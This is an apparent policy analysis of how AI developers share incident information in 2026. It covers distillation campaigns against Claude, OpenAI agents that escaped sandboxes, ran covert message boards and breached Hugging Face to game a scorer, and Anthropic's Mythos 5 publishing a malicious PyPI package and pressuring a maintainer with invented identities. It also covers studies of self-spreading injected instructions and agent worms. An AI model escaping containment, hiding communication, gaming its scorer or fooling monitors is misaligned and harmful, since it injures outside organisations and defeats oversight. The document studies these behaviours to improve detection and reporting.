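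On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests.

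The total averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily produce. An individual request may look ordinary too. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and tens of thousands of variations on a prompt, all aimed at one narrow skill. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

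Six weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter in reporting that the three companies had begun sharing information about such attacks through the Forum. The fuller text in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment.

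A developer can detect a large campaign on its own service, as Anthropic did, but other developers' records help when attackers split their activity across several services. For example, a reseller might open a few hundred accounts with each of three developers and keep each group below the level that would trigger an investigation. Each developer would have little reason to look closely until another told it which addresses or prompt patterns to search for. A developer that receives these indicators early can also block the reseller's accounts when the reseller moves to its service after being banned elsewhere.

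Comparing records also makes it easier to establish who is responsible. Anthropic writes that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms, which supported its attribution. These partners evidently exchanged information with Anthropic before the February post, and so before Bloomberg's report, but Anthropic does not say whether this happened through the Forum.

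The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI later described the same division of work in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026). The advisory names six Chinese companies and says they deliberately spread their operations over several providers to avoid detection. It recommends that developers compare activity with cloud platforms and with aggregators, services that give customers access to many companies' models. Three of the Forum's members run large cloud platforms, but none is an aggregator. xAI isn't a member either, although the advisory lists its Grok among the models the Chinese companies copied.

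OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity in a campaign against the company to the first week of July 2026. The operators wanted the model's hidden reasoning, the working notes that OpenAI withholds from users. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI recorded 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users and had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It passed its findings to the Forum and to government channels. The public learned of the campaign on 30 September. The article gives no date for the private warning, so the other members may have learned of the campaign two months before the public or only shortly before.

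A few independent researchers had meanwhile found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They tested the attack in early July and reported it to all three companies, after which it no longer worked. Their reports did not depend on any agreement between the companies. Anthropic also reported in September that Moonshot had tricked Claude into revealing its reasoning in a similar way. An exchange between developers ought to catch this sort of overlap early, but neither company's account shows whether one learned of the method from the other.

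There is also no public evidence that a shared indicator has stopped a campaign. Anthropic tightened its checks on the types of account that the copiers had used most, but it could have done that with its own records. The exchange would miss some copying. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that a company can buy other people's conversations with a model. If those people were ordinary customers, developers would have no suspicious traffic to report.

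### Whether commercial interest explains the sharing

US officials estimate that copying costs Silicon Valley developers billions of dollars in annual profit, according to an anonymous source in Bloomberg's story. Most Chinese models are open-weight and therefore cheaper to use, and a good copy can take customers from the company that paid for the original research. A shared problem of that size would give the three competitors reason enough to talk, even without a safety mission.

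They do have a safety argument. Anthropic warns that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and Meserole adds that anyone can misuse such a model without interference once its developer releases it openly. The loss of safeguards is plausible, because the copier collects answers that show skill and has no particular reason to collect refusals. But Anthropic's post doesn't include a test of how much protection a copied model lost. As of April, the US companies also hadn't shown how much Chinese progress depended on distillation. The September advisory calls distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, though Moonshot had denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model that way.

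Critics have also questioned the companies' choice of words. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, places Anthropic's accusation in a long dispute over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai refers to "so-called" adversarial distillation and observes that Anthropic used the same announcement to justify US limits on chip exports to China. Anthropic does argue in the post that the attacks strengthen the case for export controls. Fake accounts break Anthropic's terms regardless of the merits of those controls, but the announcement served commercial and political purposes as well as a protective one.

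Commercial interest seems enough to explain why the companies shared this signal, even if they also believe the safety argument. The same outsiders were harming all three, and a company that reported an attack came across as a victim and gave its competitors nothing they could use against it. Reporting a serious failure of its own agent is much less attractive to a company, since it may embarrass the company, expose it to legal claims and worry its customers. The distillation case is therefore weak evidence of whether members would promptly report agent failures through the exchange. The jailbreak repositories are slightly better evidence, because a company that contributes to one may be admitting that its own safeguards failed.

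The commercial motive also makes sharing legally harder. Bloomberg's sources said the exchange on distillation remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed them to share. Although helping each other detect fraudulent accounts resembles ordinary cybersecurity work, the people behind these accounts sell competing products at lower prices. Antitrust authorities exist to examine this kind of joint action by market leaders against cheaper rivals. Meserole said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

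### Narrow or broad membership

The Forum defends its narrow scope on practical grounds. If members share only a few kinds of information, each company can send the people who work on those problems, and those people receive material they can use. As with reporting duties, a vague mandate invites trivial material, and important information can get lost because nobody was responsible for receiving it. Members may also stop taking part if the exchange wastes their time. Meserole made a related case to Congress for building on existing channels, since trusted relationships take time to establish.

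These are good reasons to limit the subjects, but weaker reasons to limit the membership. A small developer that trains its own model may be vulnerable to the same jailbreak as OpenAI and have fewer people to find it. Adding that developer as a recipient would create no extra noise for anyone else, but it would increase the risk of leaks, and a leaked repository of working jailbreaks would be very useful to attackers. The Forum would also have to vet newcomers, some of whom might want the information for its commercial value.

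Closed membership also carries an antitrust risk. Limiting the exchange to a narrow subject keeps members from discussing prices and product plans, but if only the largest companies receive the warnings, their smaller rivals are left with less secure products. Mondaq advises companies to consider whether a safety collaboration could exclude competitors. The International Center for Law & Economics asks for favourable treatment of collaborations on safety standards if they remain open and don't discriminate. The largest developers may be moving away from that openness. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027.

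Firms that deploy agents complain that they can neither report what they observe to the Forum's exchange nor receive warnings from it, so they depend on their suppliers to relay information both ways. They also have little use for a collection of jailbreaks and would benefit more from a short notice that a certain model behaves dangerously when given access to email.

The Forum could therefore admit more recipients without sending everyone the same material. Vetted developers need the working attacks to test their models. Cloud platforms and aggregators can search for indicators of a distillation campaign without seeing the attacks, and deploying firms mostly need plain warnings about the models they use. The public doesn't need the technical details, but it can reasonably expect the Forum to publish the totals and delays it has so far kept private.

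## The Hugging Face breach and who learned of it when

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, a member of the Frontier Model Forum. Hugging Face is not a member. The two companies learned that they were investigating the same attack only when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials. This was nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and almost two months after a team at OpenAI first saw agents getting around their restrictions.

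| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents scanning OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal service | OpenAI's incident leaders, and the software's vendor a day later |
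| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on the 13th | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, source unknown | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports | The public |

### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

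Most of the internal dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that should keep them off the internet and, in most cases, away from one another. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. In May some agents began leaving notes for each other in Artifactory, and others used a flaw in it to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed both the notes and the internet access.

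The June alert led responders to a run of ExploitGym, a test in which agents must break into software through a specified weakness. The responders saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

In early July the agents' traffic caused an outage in Artifactory, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. OpenAI told the vendor, JFrog, on 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the July response had not known about the first board or understood what the communication between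 agents meant.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats this as a series of missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The most useful signal was that agents in separate runs were telling each other how to get around the controls. The May team and the June responders knew at least part of this, but the people handling the July outage apparently treated the problem as one compromised server, which they repaired. An information exchange between companies could hardly have passed on a warning that hadn't reached the people in charge at OpenAI.

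Hugging Face might also have benefited from an earlier warning. On 13 May an agent used a leaked Hugging Face access token to search for a file, and on 26 May agents found six more leaked tokens and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that the second episode is connected to the July breach, and its report does not establish that anyone knew of these logins at the time. But the July agents also relied on leaked credentials. If Hugging Face had heard in May that agents were looking for leaked credentials, it could have searched for exposed tokens and cancelled them.

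### How the two investigations met

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the first contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's research environment. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and there was no sign yet that Hugging Face was involved. The responders traced some of the agents' files to an account on an outside storage platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They found Hugging Face credentials among those files, so on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials.

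Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had stolen them. Its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service. Two unrelated attackers would be very unlikely to use the same storage account and leave traces of the same OpenAI server, though they could conceivably have stolen the same credentials.

OpenAI (2026) published its account the next day, 21 July, before it had finished investigating. It said the models had broken in to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Hugging Face also inferred that the agents wanted to cheat and thought the platform might hold reference solutions, according to a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The outside investigators later concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the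 automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and were looking for a way to fool the scorer.

That correction matters to other developers because hiding the answers would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack. But developers who read the July version already knew enough to check whether their own agents had got out. Waiting until 26 August for a better account of the motive would have delayed that check by five weeks.

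By 21 July, Hugging Face had also gained access to the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's models, through a programme for approved security teams. It had done its forensic work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines because of the safeguards on commercial models. Its complaint about those safeguards may have helped it get access, although OpenAI had an obvious reason to be generous to a company its agents had just attacked.

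### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most took no part in the attack.

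The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. At first they had about 285 transcripts. After they pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI provided more, for a total of about 1,300, including the models' unedited reasoning. The investigators estimate that the full set covered a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

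The investigators worked on seven agreed questions, including one that OpenAI had added on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, the period covered by almost all of the transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the general terms of their work. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

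The METR and Redwood investigators were not allowed to examine OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, the notes that agents left in May, or the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They could not question the model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings. But the investigators had no mandate to check who at OpenAI had ignored or misunderstood which warning, so the public has only OpenAI's account of that.

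There was too much data for the investigators to read themselves, so they left most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5 per cent of the attackers. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 transcripts also contained tool records that the agents had faked, though the cases the investigators found were small tests. The main totals are probably about right, but the details of what agents did and why are less certain.

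Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that wanting developers to keep inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the sort of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has to accidents, by law if necessary.

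Anthropic has since offered METR broader terms for an investigation of Anthropic's own incidents. It agreed to give METR an initial eight weeks and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information. These terms should allow METR to look for a wider pattern, which was not possible in the OpenAI investigation.

### Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google

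Anthropic states in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI's post of 21 July prompted it to check its own tests. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but Anthropic credits the public disclosure.

| Developer and case | Event | Public disclosure | Gap | What prompted the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July | 10 days from the first day | An internal alert |
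| Anthropic, first three cases | April at the earliest | 30 July | At least three months for the earliest | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta, one case | Date not public | 5 August | Unknown | Possibly Anthropic's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | 9 September | More than seven months | Preparing transcripts for METR |
| Google, three companies | May | 18 September | About four months | Unknown; it disclosed the case after a press inquiry |

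Anthropic began reviewing about 141,000 test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. It notified the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings three days later. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents. In the most serious case, Claude had obtained credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the affected organisations might have found out much later.

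The speed of the review did not satisfy some members of Congress. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, they pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and criticised Anthropic for refusing to give them information they had requested.

The first search also missed an incident from January, which Anthropic found in August among overlooked transcripts while collecting material for METR. Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure of that incident to 9 September. By then Anthropic had also revised its account of the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had wrongly believed that its targets were simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence that the targets were real and had acted recklessly.

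The change was largest for Mythos 5, the model whose malicious software package ran on outside systems. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model had written. Anthropic's first notice, like OpenAI's, was valuable for its facts but less reliable about the agents' motives.

Meta's disclosure probably followed from Anthropic's. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that one of Meta's models reached the internet through a misconfigured test and hacked another company. Irregular, the company running the test, said the cause was the test-environment issue that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Irregular's statement does not establish whether Meta started looking because of Anthropic's post or because Irregular had warned it.

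Google's case appears even less connected to OpenAI's disclosure. After The Wall Street Journal asked about it, Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. The model guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google may have known for some time, so the four-month gap is weak evidence of how long it took to find the problem.

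Irregular ran the tests in all of these Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. A supplier that works for several competing developers could pass warnings between them very quickly. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and a message from Irregular to its other clients that day would have reached them before Anthropic's public post. A supplier can do this only if its contracts allow it to tell one client about a failure it found while working for another.

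Testers can also publish on their own. On 4 August AISI and a second tester reported unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during tests in July, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's review of the AISI test, published on 23 October, revealed that Mythos 5 had invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malware, and that telling the model it was dealing with real people did little to stop it.

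### Late notice in the Medicare case

The agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, but OpenAI did not discover the breach until August and did not tell the government until 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said the company had taken too long. A hearing followed on 6 October.

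During the first delay, OpenAI was already looking for other cases. CTech, relaying a Reuters story from around the end of July, cited a source as saying that none of the agents in the newly discovered cases was believed to have escaped OpenAI's network. The Medicare breach had happened about six weeks earlier, but OpenAI had not yet found it, so the source may have described the known cases correctly.

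A stricter notification deadline could have shortened only the second delay, which lasted about a month. Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations it could reach, and OpenAI called Hugging Face the day it found the credentials. The difference may be partly because OpenAI needed Hugging Face to replace those credentials but needed nothing from the Australian government. That is also a good reason not to let the timing of a notice depend on the developer's own needs.

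The damage appears to have been small. The portal held aggregate data about health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. But twelve weeks is long enough for a system to have deleted some of the logs officials would need to check this.

### Working out whose agent it was

Hugging Face had detailed records but still couldn't tell whose agents had attacked it. Its later timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions reconstructed from the agents' logs on a code sandbox. Such logs can record what an agent did without identifying who was running it.

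Tracing network connections can lead to the wrong party. The agents logged in with other people's credentials and relayed traffic through public web services. They also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and launched part of the attack from it, so tracing that traffic would have led an investigator to another victim.

The best evidence that a developer's agent was involved is a specific detail found in both the victim's and the developer's records, such as a stolen credential or a storage account. The developer can then look for the run in which its agent used it. A victim cannot make this comparison alone and may not know which developer to ask. It would help if each developer had a contact who could tell victims whether its agent was involved, provided victims can safely share the details needed to check.

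Outside researchers usually have less evidence. On 28 September Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce said it could not confidently link the attempts to OpenAI, but the behaviour was consistent with activity it had recently attributed to OpenAI's agents.

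Similar behaviour is a useful lead but weak proof, because agents from different developers can develop the same habits. Wijk and colleagues note that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. Any mistake in Transluce's earlier attributions would also carry over to the Canadian case. Three days earlier, Transluce had been more definite about an attempted hack of the US Education Department's civil rights office, which it attributed to agents that appeared to come from OpenAI.

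Transluce was right to inform the Canadian government despite its doubts. Officials could check their systems without knowing whose agent had visited, and they said they had found no sign of a compromise. Knowing whose it was matters more for stopping the agent at its source and finding other targets. OpenAI was reviewing the findings and in contact with the officials, which is most likely to settle the question.

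### Tens of thousands of episodes under review

Developers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of agent behaviour by September 2026, according to an account from that month. Some of these episodes may turn out to be harmless, so the figure is not a count of breaches.

In a wider search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found no incidents beyond the four Anthropic already knew about, which together involved seven runs, or fewer than one per million flagged transcripts.

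The number of episodes also depends on the unit counted. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so it could count as about 700 episodes if each agent's run is counted, or perhaps one if victims are counted. Episodes also vary in severity. On 18 July, a Claude model that was practising tasks on random web pages submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site, where it was treated as spam. That episode could appear in the same total as the takeover of a company's servers.

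The figure also doesn't set an upper limit on the number of serious incidents, since a search can miss some, as Anthropic's first one did. Its second, much wider search found no other cases of similar or worse severity, but Anthropic does not say how many milder cases it found. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitors also accepted the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation.

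## Failures that spread from one agent to others

Agents typically found a shared message board before they joined the attack on Hugging Face. Those agents all belonged to OpenAI, but failures can also spread between agents from different organisations.

Agents can pass failures to one another through messages, files, stored memories, and software that others install. Many firms run the same model, so their agents can also fail in the same way on the same day without any contact. This looks like a spreading failure from the outside, but it calls for a different warning.

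### Messages, files and memories

In a multi-agent system, several agents divide up a job and build on each other's work. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how an error spreads through teams built with six widely used frameworks. They planted one false statement in the first agent's standing instructions, an outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six frameworks, the error reached every agent, even in teams with an agent assigned to review the others.

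How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In teams where a central agent hands out tasks, an error planted in the central agent reached every agent. When the error was planted in a worker instead, the infection rate was 9.7 per cent in one framework and 15.9 per cent in another.

Xie and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that an error grows at first if β × ρ is greater than δ. β is the chance that an agent picks up the error from one colleague in a round of messages, δ is the chance that it drops the error, and ρ measures how densely the team is connected. In a team of six where everyone reads everyone else's messages, ρ is 5. If β is 10 per cent, the error will grow at first unless agents drop it at least half the time. The values of δ that best fitted the experiments were between 0 and 0.025, so agents hardly ever corrected the error by themselves.

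Stranger ideas spread less easily. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues put six agents on a shared coding project and instructed one to spread a belief, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI over people. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash adopted the belief in AI supremacy, while those on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. Adding a short warning about self-propagating ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost immune. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, call the risk "real but currently limited". Such a general warning would probably do less against Xie's error, because a notice about a data source looks like ordinary work.

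In a second experiment, pairs of agents met briefly and then lost everything except their files. If each meeting has a probability p of passing an idea on, the idea can spread exponentially once each agent meets more than 1/p others, or more than four when p is 0.25. Some ideas changed as they spread along the chain of agents. One started as a claim that agents depended on American technology and ended as a concern for the type of computer they ran on. A warning that quoted the original text would not have covered the later versions.

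An attack can spread between agents that don't communicate directly. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of people who each had a private assistant and exchanged reports, code and other files. The researchers hid instructions in one file. An assistant that read the file could store the instructions in its memory and later copy them into a new file, which someone else's assistant would read. In groups of 3 to 12 assistants, the attack reached 38 per cent of them on average when they ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and 98 per cent when they ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In 12 larger runs, with 30 assistants and instructions hidden in three files, it reached between 60 and 100 per cent.

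The spread was uneven. In the larger runs, 53 per cent of infected assistants infected no others, while the most active fifth caused 69 per cent of transmissions. In a simulation of at most 60 time steps, one file kept infecting new readers for 41. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the assistant could have read the file again.

These figures show what a determined attacker might achieve, not how often such attacks happen. The software that ran the assistants did not screen what they stored, and the researchers needed 4,002 development runs to find instructions that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna. Self-copying instructions can also arise without an outside attacker. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites an OpenAI report that such instructions emerged while OpenAI was training its models against attacks, with no observed effect outside simulated tools.

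### Software packages and connected machines

An agent that publishes software can reach organisations it has never encountered. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its model Mythos 5 had the task of breaking into a fictional company. It found that the company's setup instructions for staff included installing a software package that didn't exist. The model wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Anthropic reports that the package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

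One of these systems was a security company's automatic scanner, which installs Python packages to check them for malware. The hidden code stole credentials from the scanner, and the model used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

PyPI's own security systems automatically removed the package, which prevented new installations but did nothing about the stolen credentials. Anthropic later gave PyPI indicators, but outsiders can't tell how long afterward because, as the AI Incident Database notes, Anthropic did not disclose when the incident happened.

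A computer worm copies itself, which Anthropic does not report the package doing. At the University of Toronto, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm driven by an open-weight model, which they describe in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, in 15 runs of seven days each. The worm devised an attack for each machine it encountered and placed working copies on an average of 20.4 machines. It took about five days to reach half the network. Most attempts to break in failed, but other copies of the worm tried again.

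The researchers had made every machine vulnerable on purpose and ran no antivirus software or active firewall, so the experiment shows that an agent can spread in this way, but not that it could get through a well-defended company. The paper had not passed peer review when they released it.

The worm is designed to run its model on captured machines, so no developer could see its requests or cut off its access. It also used public advisories to attack flaws that became known only after its model was trained. A public warning about a flaw can therefore help such a worm as well as the defenders, who need to install the fix before the worm arrives. The worm took five days to spread through half a network, which would have given defenders some time, but Guan and colleagues expect faster hardware and better models to shorten it.

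### Failures with a common cause

Firms can also fail together because they depend on the same thing, a problem researchers call monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with the formal account, in which decision-makers who use the same scoring rule all inherit its mistakes.

Switching to another developer's model may protect a firm less than it expects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. Errors coincided more among more accurate models, even when the models came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82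 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect match. Both studies scored answers to questions, so agents at work may fail together more or less often.

A supplier, rather than a shared model, can be the common cause of failures in different agents. Models from Anthropic and Meta, for example, got onto the internet through what Irregular described as the same issue in its test environment, though Anthropic's agents had passed nothing to Meta's.

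When a failure is spreading, responders have to find out who received messages, files or packages from the affected agents, then block those items and check the recipients. When agents fail because they share a faulty component, everyone who uses that component needs a warning, even if they have no connection to the affected firms. Responders waste time if they confuse the two kinds of failure. Firms that respond to a faulty model update by cutting the links between them still have the update. If they replace a model but leave an infected file in a shared folder, the next assistant that opens the file can be infected.

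Timing helps distinguish a failure that spreads between agents from a fault they have in common. When a failure spreads, an agent fails after receiving something from another affected agent. A common fault can appear in unconnected firms at about the same time, often after they have all installed the same update. Sometimes a failure involves both. In each simulation in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, all the assistants ran on the same model, so an instruction that worked on one was likely to work on the next. The paper did not test groups that mixed models.

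### What a few hours are worth

In this illustration with invented numbers, one agent fails, and each affected agent affects two others an hour later and then no more. New cases double every hour, so the total after n hours is 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. After six hours, 127 agents have been affected, 64 of them in the latest round. If a warning then cuts the spread to an average of 0.5 new cases per agent, those 64 lead to 32 more, then 16, then 8 and so on, or about 64 more in total.

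| Warning arrives after | Already affected | Still to come | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 127 | about 64 | about 191 |
| 12 hours | 8,191 | about 4,096 | about 12,287 |

Waiting another six hours makes the final total about 64 times as large, but this result depends heavily on the assumed rate of spread. In the larger runs of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each assistant infected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others, so the example's rate of two is near the top of that range. At a rate of 1.3, about 18 agents would be affected if the warning arrived after six hours, and about 98 if it arrived after twelve.

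Doubling also assumes an unlimited supply of new victims. In the simulations with 30 assistants, infections grew at a roughly steady rate of about one every two time steps, because uninfected assistants didn't often come across an infected file. The Toronto worm also spread at a steady pace at first, then slowed as it ran out of easy targets. When growth is steady, waiting twice as long leads to about twice the damage, so acting quickly still matters, but much less. Both experiments were small, and a network of millions of agents could behave differently.

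The calculation also treats all agents as equally connected, although a few did most of the spreading in the simulations. It assumes that everyone acts on the warning at once and that no old file starts the spread again. It measures time from the first failure, but nobody can send a warning until someone notices the failure.

### Signals that help to stop a cascade

A firm that hears of a spreading failure first needs to know whether it is exposed, so the warning has to name the shared dependencies, including the model and its version, the harness, the packages and the suppliers. The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* ran on OpenClaw, a popular harness that let them write to memory unchecked and contact outside services by default. Someone using OpenClaw with a different model would also have needed the warning.

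Knowing where a failure began helps responders decide where to look next. An error has probably reached every agent if it began in a central one, but it may still be easy to contain if it began at the edge of the network. Responders can also check the most widely shared files first, since much of the spread happens through a few of them.

Investigators need the messages that agents exchanged to find that point. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that testing only the final answers doesn't show which agents amplified an error and which corrected it. They measured how single agents respond to errors and used this to predict how far errors would spread through a system. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual results, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. A firm might therefore be able to identify the agents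 most likely to pass on errors before anything goes wrong.

How fast a failure spreads determines whether people have time to respond. Security staff can deal with a worm that takes five days to infect half a network. In the teams where Xie's agents all read each other's messages, the error reached nearly every agent within three message steps, probably before a person could have opened an alert, so only an automatic block would have been in time.

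The most useful information to share may be what stopped the failure and what didn't. Xie and colleagues built a filter that checks claims as they pass between agents and sends false ones back for correction. With the filter, 89 to 94 per cent of runs ended without the error in the final result, depending on how strictly it checked. When the filter still detected false claims but no longer blocked them, the figure fell to 3.1 per cent, barely above the 2.2 per cent with no defence. Asking agents to review their own messages worked in only about a third of runs. Another firm could save days by reading these results in a shared report.

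Reports should also make clear which facts come from the agents' own records. Guan's worm sometimes rewrote its own code, so the researchers checked directly which machines it had taken over instead of relying on its logs.

### Why no single firm sees the whole chain

In the package case, PyPI had the package, the owners of 15 systems had any traces it left, and Anthropic had the transcript that showed where it came from. Anthropic was best placed to connect this evidence, but it didn't look until OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. If an agent runs on an open-weight model, there may be no company in Anthropic's position.

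For this reason, Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want reporting to cover the whole supply chain through which agents reach their users. Software registries such as PyPI are an obvious addition, since they can notice malicious packages without training models themselves. A firm that lets agents write to shared folders could likewise report a file that changes how its assistants behave, even if it doesn't know who wrote the file.

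Automatic alerts could help firms combine what they know about a failure faster. One firm's software would detect a problem and notify other firms, whose software would act on the notice immediately. But this would also link previously unconnected firms, and a false alert could spread among them in the same way.

Agents seem especially likely to believe a false alert. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims through ordinary messages rather than an agent's standing instructions. A plain false claim hardly ever corrupted the final result in most settings. When presented as an urgent security fix, it did so in 77 to 100 per cent of tasks in five of the six frameworks. Agents that act on alerts would give another opening to attackers who already plant false data in honeypots.

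False alarms can spread too. One filter tested in *Share-Borne AI Virus* caught every infected memory from the main attack, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. A single firm can correct four mistakes, but if each one prompts a hundred other firms to delete files or shut down agents, the defence may do more harm than the original failure.

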